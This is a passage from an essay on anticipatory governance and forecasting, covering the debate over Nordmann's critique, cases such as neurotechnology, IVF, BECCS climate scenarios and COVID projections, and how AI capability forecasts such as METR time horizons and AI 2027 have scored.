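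Urueña thinks Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow, and distinguishes four ways of using a picture of the future. For the factory headsets, a predictive exercise would estimate how many firms will use them by 2040. A strategic one would pick a goal, such as headsets that can't store data, and work out the steps towards it. An exploratory one would compare several stories about how the headsets might change working life. A "critical-hermeneutic" one would examine the promises people are already making about them, including who makes the promises, what they assume and who stands to gain. Urueña says Nordmann attacks the predictive kind, which the founders of anticipatory governance also reject, and that Nordmann himself recommends the critical-hermeneutic kind under another name.

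Urueña's second point is correct, and it means that part of the dispute is about terminology. Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, looked up the histories of "anticipation", "prediction", "foresight" and related words and found that their meanings overlap, which adds to the confusion. But Urueña's first point isn't quite fair. Nordmann includes knowledge of what *might* happen, "no matter how tentative or qualified", so his criticism also covers many exploratory exercises.

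Urueña's better argument is that nobody can judge these exercises in the abstract, because so much depends on how people run them. The evidence on how people have run them gives Nordmann some support. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023) examined 17 published exercises. Most explored a technology's possible effects, and only five openly questioned its purposes. Some of those five still assumed that the technology would go ahead and discussed how to promote it with fewer problems. The sample was small and exploratory, but this is the loss of freedom that Nordmann described, and it happened in projects whose organisers had rejected prediction.

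### Technologies that became real

Mind-reading is now a fair test of the distinction, because a limited version exists. In 2023 a woman who could no longer speak clearly used brain implants to produce 62 words a minute, well under half the speed of conversation. In August 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers reported decoding sentences that four volunteers with implants had only imagined saying, with about three-quarters of the words correct at best. The system could also pick up inner speech that users had not meant to share, so the researchers tested a lock that opened only when the user thought of a password.

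Nordmann was right that the 2020 date had no sound basis and that ordinary progress with spelling devices was unlikely to lead to reading thoughts. The new systems took a different route, decoding brain activity linked to speech. But he had also said that anticipating the effects on privacy required knowledge that was unavailable in principle. People in 2007 would have recognised the privacy problem that arose, and users still wanted to keep some thoughts to themselves. The speculators did get the setting wrong, because they mostly imagined outsiders spying on people, while the first practical worry was that a patient's own device might voice thoughts the patient wanted to keep private.

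Acting early may have helped in one case. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, partly out of concern about devices that did not yet exist. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered a company to delete data that a consumer headset had collected from a former senator. He had campaigned for the amendment, so the case was not an accidental test, but the court did apply the amendment to a device already in use.

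In vitro fertilisation (IVF) gives a longer record. In 1971, seven years before the first IVF birth, the physiologist Robert Edwards and the lawyer David Sharpe discussed its legal and ethical problems in *Nature*, including the possibility of choosing embryos by sex to avoid diseases that mainly affect boys. Edwards had good grounds for raising this, since he and a colleague had already sexed rabbit embryos. In 1990, doctors reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for sex. Attitudes to IVF changed once healthy children had been born, as Nordmann would expect, but parents still had the same reasons for wanting to avoid a fatal disease.

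Nordmann offers fracking, the use of high-pressure fluid to release gas from rock, as a case where looking ahead did damage. He says policymakers missed the rise of this old technique because they were watching for the latest inventions. But many people missed it because they relied on a trivial future, in which the world they knew would continue. American gas production had been disappointing for years, and in the 2000s companies expected this to continue, so they planned terminals to import gas. One of the largest, at Sabine Pass in Louisiana, opened in 2008 but was exporting gas by 2016.

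Sea-level rise is another case in which people have prepared for a transformed future. In 2007 Nordmann remarked that nobody was calling for ethical reflection on life in a world under water. In 2014 he added that we do not try to anticipate how people might govern themselves after surrendering the coasts. Australia and Tuvalu, a Pacific country of low coral islands, did almost exactly that in a 2023 treaty. Under the treaty, up to 280 Tuvaluans a year can initially move to Australia, and Tuvalu will remain a state regardless of sea-level rise. Tuvaluans have good reason to settle their legal position before any loss of land, even though a country without land would be a profoundly different world.

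Experts can also disagree about which side of the line a development falls on. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of a nuclear chain reaction, though he didn't yet know which element would sustain one. By early 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, physicists in several countries could see how it might work. Because the line can move this fast, it is little help to anyone who has to decide years ahead which technologies to discuss.

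Nordmann wrote in 2014 that brain-machine interfaces, targeted drug delivery and solar-powered aeroplanes, among other things, existed only as hopes and promises, but early versions of all three already existed. Paralysed patients had been spelling words through such interfaces when he wrote his 2007 essay. A solar-powered aeroplane had carried one pilot through the night in 2010, and in 2013 American regulators had approved a breast cancer drug that uses an antibody to carry poison to tumour cells. He presumably had grander versions in mind. If so, his distinction should apply to particular claims rather than to whole technologies. In 2014 overnight solar flight with one pilot was a fact, but a solar airliner with 300 passengers was still a vision, and anyone asked to prepare for the airliner could have listed what engineers still had to invent.

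## How forecasts could preserve the status quo

An airline that expects no solar airliner for fifty years will order more kerosene-burning aircraft, and manufacturers with full order books will have less reason to design anything else. The forecast may then come true partly because the airline believed it. Critics who say that forecasts preserve the status quo sometimes mean this and sometimes make one of three other claims, and each of the four needs its own evidence. Forecasters may extend present trends and so take present institutions for granted, analysts may compare only the options that people in power already consider feasible, and a small group of experts may decide which futures anyone discusses.

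| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters extend present trends | They usually predict too little change | They err equally in both directions, or the trend itself points to upheaval |
| Analysts list only options the authorities find feasible | Workable options vanish between the first discussion and the final plan, with no technical reason given | The options reach decision-makers, who openly vote them down |
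| People help a performative forecast come true | Investors or officials change course after seeing it, while similar people who haven't seen it don't | They had already chosen that course, or their reaction prevents the outcome |
| Experts control which futures people discuss | Outsiders get a hearing only if the experts' sponsors approve | Outsiders produce rival forecasts and change policy |

### Extending a trend

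In the 1970s, electricity companies in the American north-west expected demand to keep growing quickly, and a public agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System, started building five nuclear power stations. Costs soared, electricity prices rose, and customers used less power than forecast. The forecast had supported the existing policy of building large stations until the agency ran out of money. It finished one station and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983.

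Aykut (2022) says that energy scenarios often exaggerate current trends and leave policy questions to experts, though they can also start a debate about alternatives. A long run of errors in the same direction would be the best evidence of such a bias, and the International Energy Agency's solar projections provide one. In the 2010s the agency's main scenarios repeatedly showed the world adding solar panels at a fairly steady yearly rate, while the actual rate kept rising. The agency replied that these were projections based on existing and announced policies, but an investor who treated them as forecasts would have underestimated solar power year after year.

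People can also assume continuity without drawing a trend line. Bacevic reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government's behavioural advisers agreed that measures used in Asia were unlikely to work in Britain, because they presumed that the British were less disciplined. Most people then obeyed the first lockdown. Most scholars also failed to foresee Yugoslavia's collapse, but Bacevic describes an exception. Bogdan Denitch, a Yugoslav-born sociologist in New York, wrote in 1976 about the country's ethnic divisions and the likelihood of violent conflict. Bacevic suggests that he saw this more clearly because his standing, unlike that of many specialists, didn't depend on Yugoslavia's survival. With so many scholars studying the country, he could also have been right by luck.

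Extending a trend can lead to a radical conclusion, however. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that known reserves of aluminium would last 100 years if people kept using it at the same rate. But consumption was growing by 6.4 per cent a year. With that growth, the reserves would last:

ln(1 + 0.064 × 100) ÷ 0.064 ≈ 31 years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Even five times the reserves would last only about 55 years. Miners have since found much more ore, so aluminium did not run out, but the arithmetic shows how a trend can imply that it must eventually stop.

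The MIT team built a computer model of population, industrial output, food, resources and pollution. When they let growth continue, the model usually ended in collapse before 2100. They called for an end to growth in population and industrial capital, and showed that policies that stabilised the model if started in 1975 failed to do so if started in 2000. The team used these projections to attack growth, which nearly every government had as a goal.

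The Club of Rome, which commissioned the work, was a well-connected organisation that The New York Review of Books described as a group of businessmen and scientists. According to Science for the People's *The Limits to Capitalist Growth*, its founder, Aurelio Peccei, managed a consulting firm affiliated with the manufacturers Fiat and Olivetti. The model also treated the world as a single unit, so it could not show who would have to give up what. In 1976 a team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina responded with a model designed around meeting everyone's basic needs, and blamed scarcity on the unequal distribution of power. A forecast can therefore challenge existing policy with little attention to who holds power. Governments continued to pursue growth despite the forecast.

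### Who paid for the future

The claim that experts control which futures people discuss goes back to the Cold War. Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, reconstructs the argument from foundation and UNESCO archives, published work and interviews with surviving participants. Some key archives are closed, and historians have barely explored the Eastern European material.

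In 1964 Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, published a large forecasting study that used the Delphi method. They asked experts how probable various developments were, from mining on the moon to nuclear war, and when to expect them. They then told the experts the majority view and invited them to revise their answers. Helmer and Gordon took growing agreement as a sign of accuracy, although experts who move towards the majority may just be copying it. A quarter of the experts called nuclear war highly probable. Critics objected that the study assessed the probability of such a war without asking whether anyone wanted it.

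One of these critics was Robert Jungk, a journalist who had lived in exile from Nazi Germany. In 1965 he compared the American forecasters to cowboys and warned that they were close to producing the conflict they were predicting. With Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, he wrote in 1969 that governments, armed forces and large corporations paid for at least four-fifths of work on the future. Jungk and Galtung feared that rich countries would define the future for everyone, and that poor ones would accept "catching up" as their only goal. Ossip Flechtheim, who had coined the word "futurology", thought forecasting was deeply conservative because it kept projecting the destructive trends of the present.

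Andersson's clearest evidence of control is the Ford Foundation's funding of the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel. In the early 1960s the foundation paid him to study the future of democratic institutions, partly to offer poor countries a liberal alternative to Marxist planning. He became more interested in how anyone can know the future. Foundation staff complained that he had strayed from the goal, and they did not renew the grant when it expired in 1967. American interest in France also seems to have waned after President de Gaulle withdrew from NATO's military command, which may have influenced their decision. Losing the grant did not silence de Jouvenel, and his book became a standard work for critics of forecasting.

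Control was harsher in the Soviet bloc. When futurists met in Bucharest in 1972, a Communist Party representative objected to the "s" in "futures" because the party recognised only one future. Yet forecasting also helped dissenters there. In Czechoslovakia, Radovan Richta's group argued that changes in industry required a Marxism with more room for individuals. During the Prague Spring of 1968, the group's work inspired civilian societies devoted to the future.

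*The Future of the World* (Andersson, 2018) describes the wider dispute over forecasting as one between a closed science of probabilities and an open future, but a small group can control the discussion of an open future too. Critics of forecasting helped found the World Futures Studies Federation, which was open to several views of the future, yet by 1980 nearly four-fifths of its members came from Europe or North America. It had turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania in 1973 because its scientific committee doubted that an African country could organise a conference.

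Energy policy offers a better test of whether control over forecasts affects policy. *The Politics of Anticipatory Expertise* (Aykut, Demortain and Benbouzid, 2019) cites Wynne's 1984 argument that a global energy model built near Vienna limited "what policies are even conceivable". It also describes activists in the 1970s who used new modelling techniques to propose different futures. In West Germany, opponents of nuclear power published a plan in 1980 for doing without oil and uranium, and a parliamentary commission that year compared paths with and without nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents and the rise of the Green Party probably mattered more than any model, but the established experts clearly had not kept the idea of giving up nuclear power off the agenda. According to Aykut's *Reassembling Energy Policy*, both public and private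 bodies use forecasts to choose investments and to support or attack government policy.

### How an untested technology became a normal assumption

A performative forecast helps to create the future it predicts, so it preserves the status quo only if that future resembles the present. In the classic example, which the American sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. Other performative forecasts speed up change. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He later revised the predicted pace to every two years, and from the 1990s chip companies used a shared timetable based on the trend to plan research and coordinate with suppliers.

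In *The politics of anticipation*, Beck and Mahony (2018) describe a projection about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) that may have had this effect. In BECCS, farmers grow crops that absorb carbon dioxide, power stations burn the crops, and engineers capture the gas and bury it. On a large enough scale, this could reverse some earlier emissions.

In 2007 climate modellers were choosing the lowest of four pathways, a set that also included RCP8.5. Only one group had produced a pathway as low as 2.6 watts per square metre, and it needed BECCS on a vast scale. Several scientists argued that leaving it out would itself be a political choice, since nobody would then study that future. A committee checked the calculations and asked whether other groups could reproduce the result. They could, but all four new versions also relied on BECCS. Beck and Mahony point out that the modellers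 had tested whether the pathway was technically consistent, whereas earlier scenario writers had cared more about whether a future was socially plausible.

The RCP2.6 pathway seemed to show that the world could still keep warming below 2°C, and it informed the Paris Agreement of 2015. By then, scenarios routinely assumed carbon removal. In 101 of the 116 scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 assessment that gave a likely chance of staying below 2°C, the world removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted at some point after 2050.

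Part of the reason is how models compare costs over time. Modellers commonly discount future costs by about 5 per cent a year, and many models then choose the cheapest way to meet a target. Suppose it costs $50 to avoid emitting a tonne today and $200 to remove one in sixty years:

- At 5 per cent a year, the future removal counts as 200 ÷ 1.05⁶⁰ ≈ $11, so the model waits.
- At 2 per cent, it counts as 200 ÷ 1.02⁶⁰ ≈ $61, so the model cuts emissions now.

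A choice about how much to care about later generations can thus look like a finding about technology. Beck and Mahony add that relying on future carbon removal favours today's high emitters, who have to do less now. They also say that changes in behaviour and society received little attention because the models focused on a carbon price.

Their account is a reconstruction from published work. It shows convincingly that negative emissions moved from one group's experimental model into ordinary policy discussion, but not that governments would have cut emissions faster without them. Demand from policymakers, especially in the European Union, had also encouraged modellers to study low-emission pathways, so the two groups influenced each other. RCP2.6 changed what negotiators discussed much more than it changed the use of removal technology. By 2023, BECCS and all the other new removal methods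 together captured little more than a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the scenarios typically needed billions later in the century.

The list of options widened in 2018, when the IPCC's report on 1.5°C highlighted a pathway with no BECCS, in which people used far less energy. But governments had agreed on the targets three years earlier. RCP2.6 also helped keep an ambitious goal alive, so it supported a change in what governments aimed for while making it easier to delay the action needed to achieve it.

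### Open workshops and ordinary plans

Options can also disappear after people have discussed them. In *Is anticipatory governance opening up or closing down future possibilities?*, Muiderman, Vervoort and colleagues (2023) studied climate planning in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. According to an earlier version in Muiderman's thesis, they reviewed documents from 21 countries and looked closely at 12 planning exercises, three in each region, that explicitly aimed to influence policy. They interviewed 41 people who had designed the exercises or used the results, and held six group discussions with officials, researchers and civil society representatives.

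Many exercises began with an open discussion of uncertainty and ended in a conventional plan. In Bangladesh, Dutch consultants wrote four stories about the future of the river delta, which officials could use to test any policy. A second team wanted to check and extend the stories with computer models. The Dutch team objected, but officials ended up with two scenarios in economic terms, and the four stories went into an annex. In Burkina Faso, organisers used several plausible futures to help revise the rural development plan, but policymakers mainly valued the exercise as technical help with reducing risks. One person in West Africa described discussion-based scenarios as what planners use when they can't afford a simulation.

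Planning in Central America was more open. Costa Rica ran thousands of computer scenarios, then held workshops to imagine deeper emissions cuts than the models had shown. One exercise in 2020 involved 350 people. But the researchers included Costa Rica as a contrast, even though it fell outside the income limit they used for the other countries, so it doesn't show how often planning stays open. Its government was also committed to ambitious climate policy, which may explain the result better than the workshops do.

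Four of the researchers worked for the agricultural programme that had run several of the exercises, so they had good access but were partly judging their colleagues' work. They don't seem to have been lenient, since they concluded that much of this work had been absorbed into ordinary planning.

The argument's main weakness is its step from technocratic planning to preserving the status quo. A ten-year plan to move a coastal town inland could be technocratic and still disrupt thousands of lives. The researchers did not compare these countries with similar ones that had held no exercises, and they think the discussions made policy more inclusive than it would otherwise have been. They do show that officials often kept the parts that fitted existing plans, as did the foreign donors and consultants who paid for and designed much of the work. They found this whatever method the organisers had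 started with, including in exercises that gave no probabilities.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. A week later the government ordered a lockdown. Because the projection assumed no action, the much lower death toll did not prove it wrong. The projection helped bring about one of the most drastic changes in British daily life since the Second World War.

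A forecaster who expects people to react can sometimes allow for it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a serious epidemic if nobody issues a warning, and every 10 points of announced probability prompts enough precautions to lower the chance by 5 points. If *p* is the announced probability, the actual probability is:

0.6 − 0.5*p*

A forecaster who announces a 60 per cent chance of an epidemic will be wrong if people respond with precautions that lower the chance to 30 per cent. Announcing 40 per cent would be accurate if the resulting precautions lowered the chance to exactly 40 per cent. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that some forecast will remain accurate after it is announced, as long as people's reaction changes smoothly with the announcement. To find that forecast, the forecaster would also have to know how people will react, which may be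 harder than predicting the epidemic.

It is often unclear whether a warning worked. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might misread the new year's date, and few serious failures followed. Countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few. That suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, though those countries may have benefited from software that others repaired. The warning about CFCs is a clearer success, since scientists could measure the gases in the air.

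Andersson credits large computer simulations with helping to inspire the peace and environmental movements, which used pictures of a threatened world to demand action. Forecasts of disaster can therefore mobilise people against existing policy. But their response may protect existing arrangements, as when a town responds to a flood warning only by raising its wall. Muiderman and colleagues heard of a case in Cambodia in which someone used information from a futures project to take land from smallholders, a change in ownership that did little to challenge the powerful.

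### What officials gain by not predicting

A government that wants to avoid acting may prefer not to have a forecast that could force it to act. Bacevic and McGoey (2024), in *Liberal fatalism, COVID 19 and the politics of impossibility*, argue that British ministers used uncertainty to avoid acting in 2020. A government exercise simulating a flu pandemic had shown in 2016 that the health service would not cope, and the risk was on the government's official register. Yet Prime Minister Boris Johnson missed five emergency meetings on the virus in January and February, and ministers cited gaps in the science to explain why they had not done more. Bacevic and McGoey call such claims "insurance against political liability", because voters find it hard to blame a minister for something nobody could have known.

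They accept that no one can establish the ministers' motives. Some of the uncertainty was real, since in early March nobody knew how long immunity would last. They also say that the government first used uncertainty to justify doing little and later to justify stricter measures. The claim of ignorance protected ministers from blame in both cases, but it protected the existing policy only in the first. The public inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

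Bacevic's British Academy paper offers an explanation of how ignorance can arise without anyone wanting it. One group of advisers modelled the virus and another studied behaviour, but nobody had the job of working out how news about the virus would change behaviour. British universities also reward researchers for influencing policy, so scientists with access to ministers had a reason to stick to the questions ministers asked. This arrangement made it unlikely that anyone would produce a forecast, so nobody needed to suppress one. Guston's complaint about the "ethical ostrich" applies here, since people who decline to look ahead leave other people's plans in place.

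### Which effects depend on probabilities

The evidence is strongest for the loss of options. In Bangladesh, the four stories moved from the plan to the annex, although nobody can say what the government would have done if they had stayed. Control by experts and their sponsors is also well documented, but outsiders broke it in Germany's energy debate. Extending trends has sometimes made forecasters underestimate change, as with solar power, but it also produced *The Limits to Growth*, which warned of collapse. It is plausible that performative forecasts protect existing policy. Negative emissions are the best example, but Beck and Mahony do not show that governments would otherwise have cut emissions sooner.

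All of these effects can occur without probabilities. RCP2.6 was not assigned one, and neither were most of the scenarios that officials in the four regions turned into ordinary plans. But probabilities make one kind of circular reasoning easier. Suppose a city council asks a consultant how likely it is that the city centre will be car-free by 2040. The consultant says 5 per cent, mainly because councillors have always voted against banning cars. The councillors then drop the idea as unrealistic, although the figure was largely a forecast of their own vote.

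A workshop organiser could make the same mistake by leaving the car-free centre off a list of plausible futures, but the 5 per cent figure looks more like a fact about the world. As with climate policy, the remedy is to give a separate probability for each decision the council could make, so that the councillors would have to decide whether they wanted a car-free centre.

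## How AI risk is forecast and how the forecasts have done

The date when AI systems reach a given ability depends partly on what companies decide to build and what governments decide to allow. Forecasters have published dates and probabilities anyway, and as of December 2026 enough time has passed to score some of them. Scoring works for forecasts of ability, such as when an AI system will win a gold medal at a mathematics contest, but it hardly works for forecasts of catastrophe, because most of those give a small probability of a single event decades away.

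Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research institute RAND, defines AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Others use stricter or looser definitions, so two forecasters who predict different dates may not disagree.

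### Surveys, panels and markets

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answer was an even chance by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Most of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from the wording.

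A survey measures what experts believe. Treating those beliefs as a forecast assumes that people who build AI can also predict it, and the evidence for that is weak. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which the experts' predicted dates looked no different from those of non-experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to improve forecasts of AI risk with tournaments and panels. In 2022 its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. When the institute repeats a question, it can see whether the same people have changed their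 minds.

The wording of the panel's question also matters. One critic, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), objected that the panel offered three scenarios for 2030 and that even the slowest was close to AGI. A sceptic could choose the slowest, but that answer would not show how sceptical they were.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median date for AGI as 2050, but that date assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The typical expert put the chance of such agreement at only 80 per cent. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

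On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and a price of 30 cents suggests a 30 per cent chance. Markets respond quickly to news but work badly for distant events. Suppose a trader sees a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2046, the contract pays out only at the end of that year, and the trader can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. With 20 years to wait, the contract is worth at most:

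$0.50 ÷ 1.04²⁰ ≈ $0.23

If other traders thought the same way, the price would imply a 23 per cent chance when everyone believed it was 50. Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by scoring its users instead of taking their money. Its median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting website needs a definition of AGI it can check, and that such definitions tend to be easier to meet than the ones in surveys, which leads to earlier dates.

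### Time horizons

Other forecasters extrapolate from trends. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared the growth of computing power with estimates of how much the human brain uses, and reached a median forecast of about 2050 for transformative AI. The estimates for the brain differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the date by decades.

The best-known trend now comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

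chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)*ᵏ*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, not to how long the model works.

In May 2026 METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, reports a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours and objects that such a low success rate shows little about reliability. The 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. These two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.84, and on the same curve the model would reach 95 per cent success only on tasks of about half an hour.

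Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the curve fits poorly in places. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

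Extrapolating also requires a doubling time. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. From 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach a month of human work, about 167 hours, in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

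The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the figures for how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those figures could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

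It is harder to know how well the trend applies to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways METR's tasks differ from such work, all of which METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, the models don't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models asked to design new evaluations did not produce one that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

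Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that progress on real work is much slower. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's staff could hand over to a model with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than the METR trend predicts. This is useful evidence, but staff choose which tasks to hand over. If they give a better model vaguer instructions or messier problems, the figures will understate its progress.

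### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming at a leading American company, speed up its research and become superintelligent, all within 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Each added event makes the whole story less likely. If ten independent events each have an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. *AI 2027* is therefore a scenario rather than a forecast, although its timing matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

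Kokotajlo and his colleagues also publish forecasts, which have moved in both directions. The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automation, then superintelligence | Both during 2027, in the scenario |
| Late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| February 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | 2029 |
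| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely during 2027 |

After the date in the AI 2027 scenario was pushed back in late 2025, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry because he felt misled. If a change of date made him feel misled, he had presumably read the scenario as a forecast. Vice President Vance had also mentioned the scenario.

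The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the milestone for programmers forward by more than a year. By August the group preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Someone whom AI makes twice as fast has an uplift of 2, and the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates as an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months:

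log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date around May 2028, but the current uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

The main cause of the November change was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance. If METR is right, that model badly underestimated progress. The forecasters sensibly changed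 their forecasts and looked for the error, but the new dates depend heavily on an estimate for one company, and its range is wide.

These forecasts now also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so strictly speaking they are projections. If no AI researcher of this kind exists by 2028, the model may have been wrong, or companies and governments may have chosen to slow down.

### How forecasts of ability have scored

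When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI performance, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
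| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better language models raised the scores on all four questions, so the questions are not independent. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than rules that assumed no change or a continuing trend, but the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

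Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 often overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent. Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, scored her own forecasts for 2025 and found that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark. But she had underestimated AI companies' annualised revenue, which reached about $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion she expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. They later revised this to 75 per cent, and by August the group's range was 70 to 90 per cent.

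Such percentages depend on which prediction is used for comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that coding time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve they had published, which contained an error. The scenario's political predictions for mid-2026 have done worse. China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and leading American companies have not secured themselves against well-resourced criminals.

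Several forecasts for the end of 2026 can now be scored, at least provisionally. In April and May, the expert panel predicted the longest 80 per cent time horizon that METR would report by December. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and Mythos reached 3.1 hours before it closed. Stronger models have appeared since, so the forecasts were almost certainly too low.

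Cotra's median for the 50 per cent horizon was 24 hours. The May figure of about 16 hours had already passed the low end of her range, but METR's change of tasks makes an exact score difficult. She also predicted 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks. The index stood at 161 in August and was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate it would reach about 167 by the end of December, close to her forecast. She did worse on mathematics. She thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal, but AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026.

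In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30 per cent or less. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, had been solved at the time. In November 2026, 14 years before the deadline, mathematicians and AI solved a second by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert's Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored.

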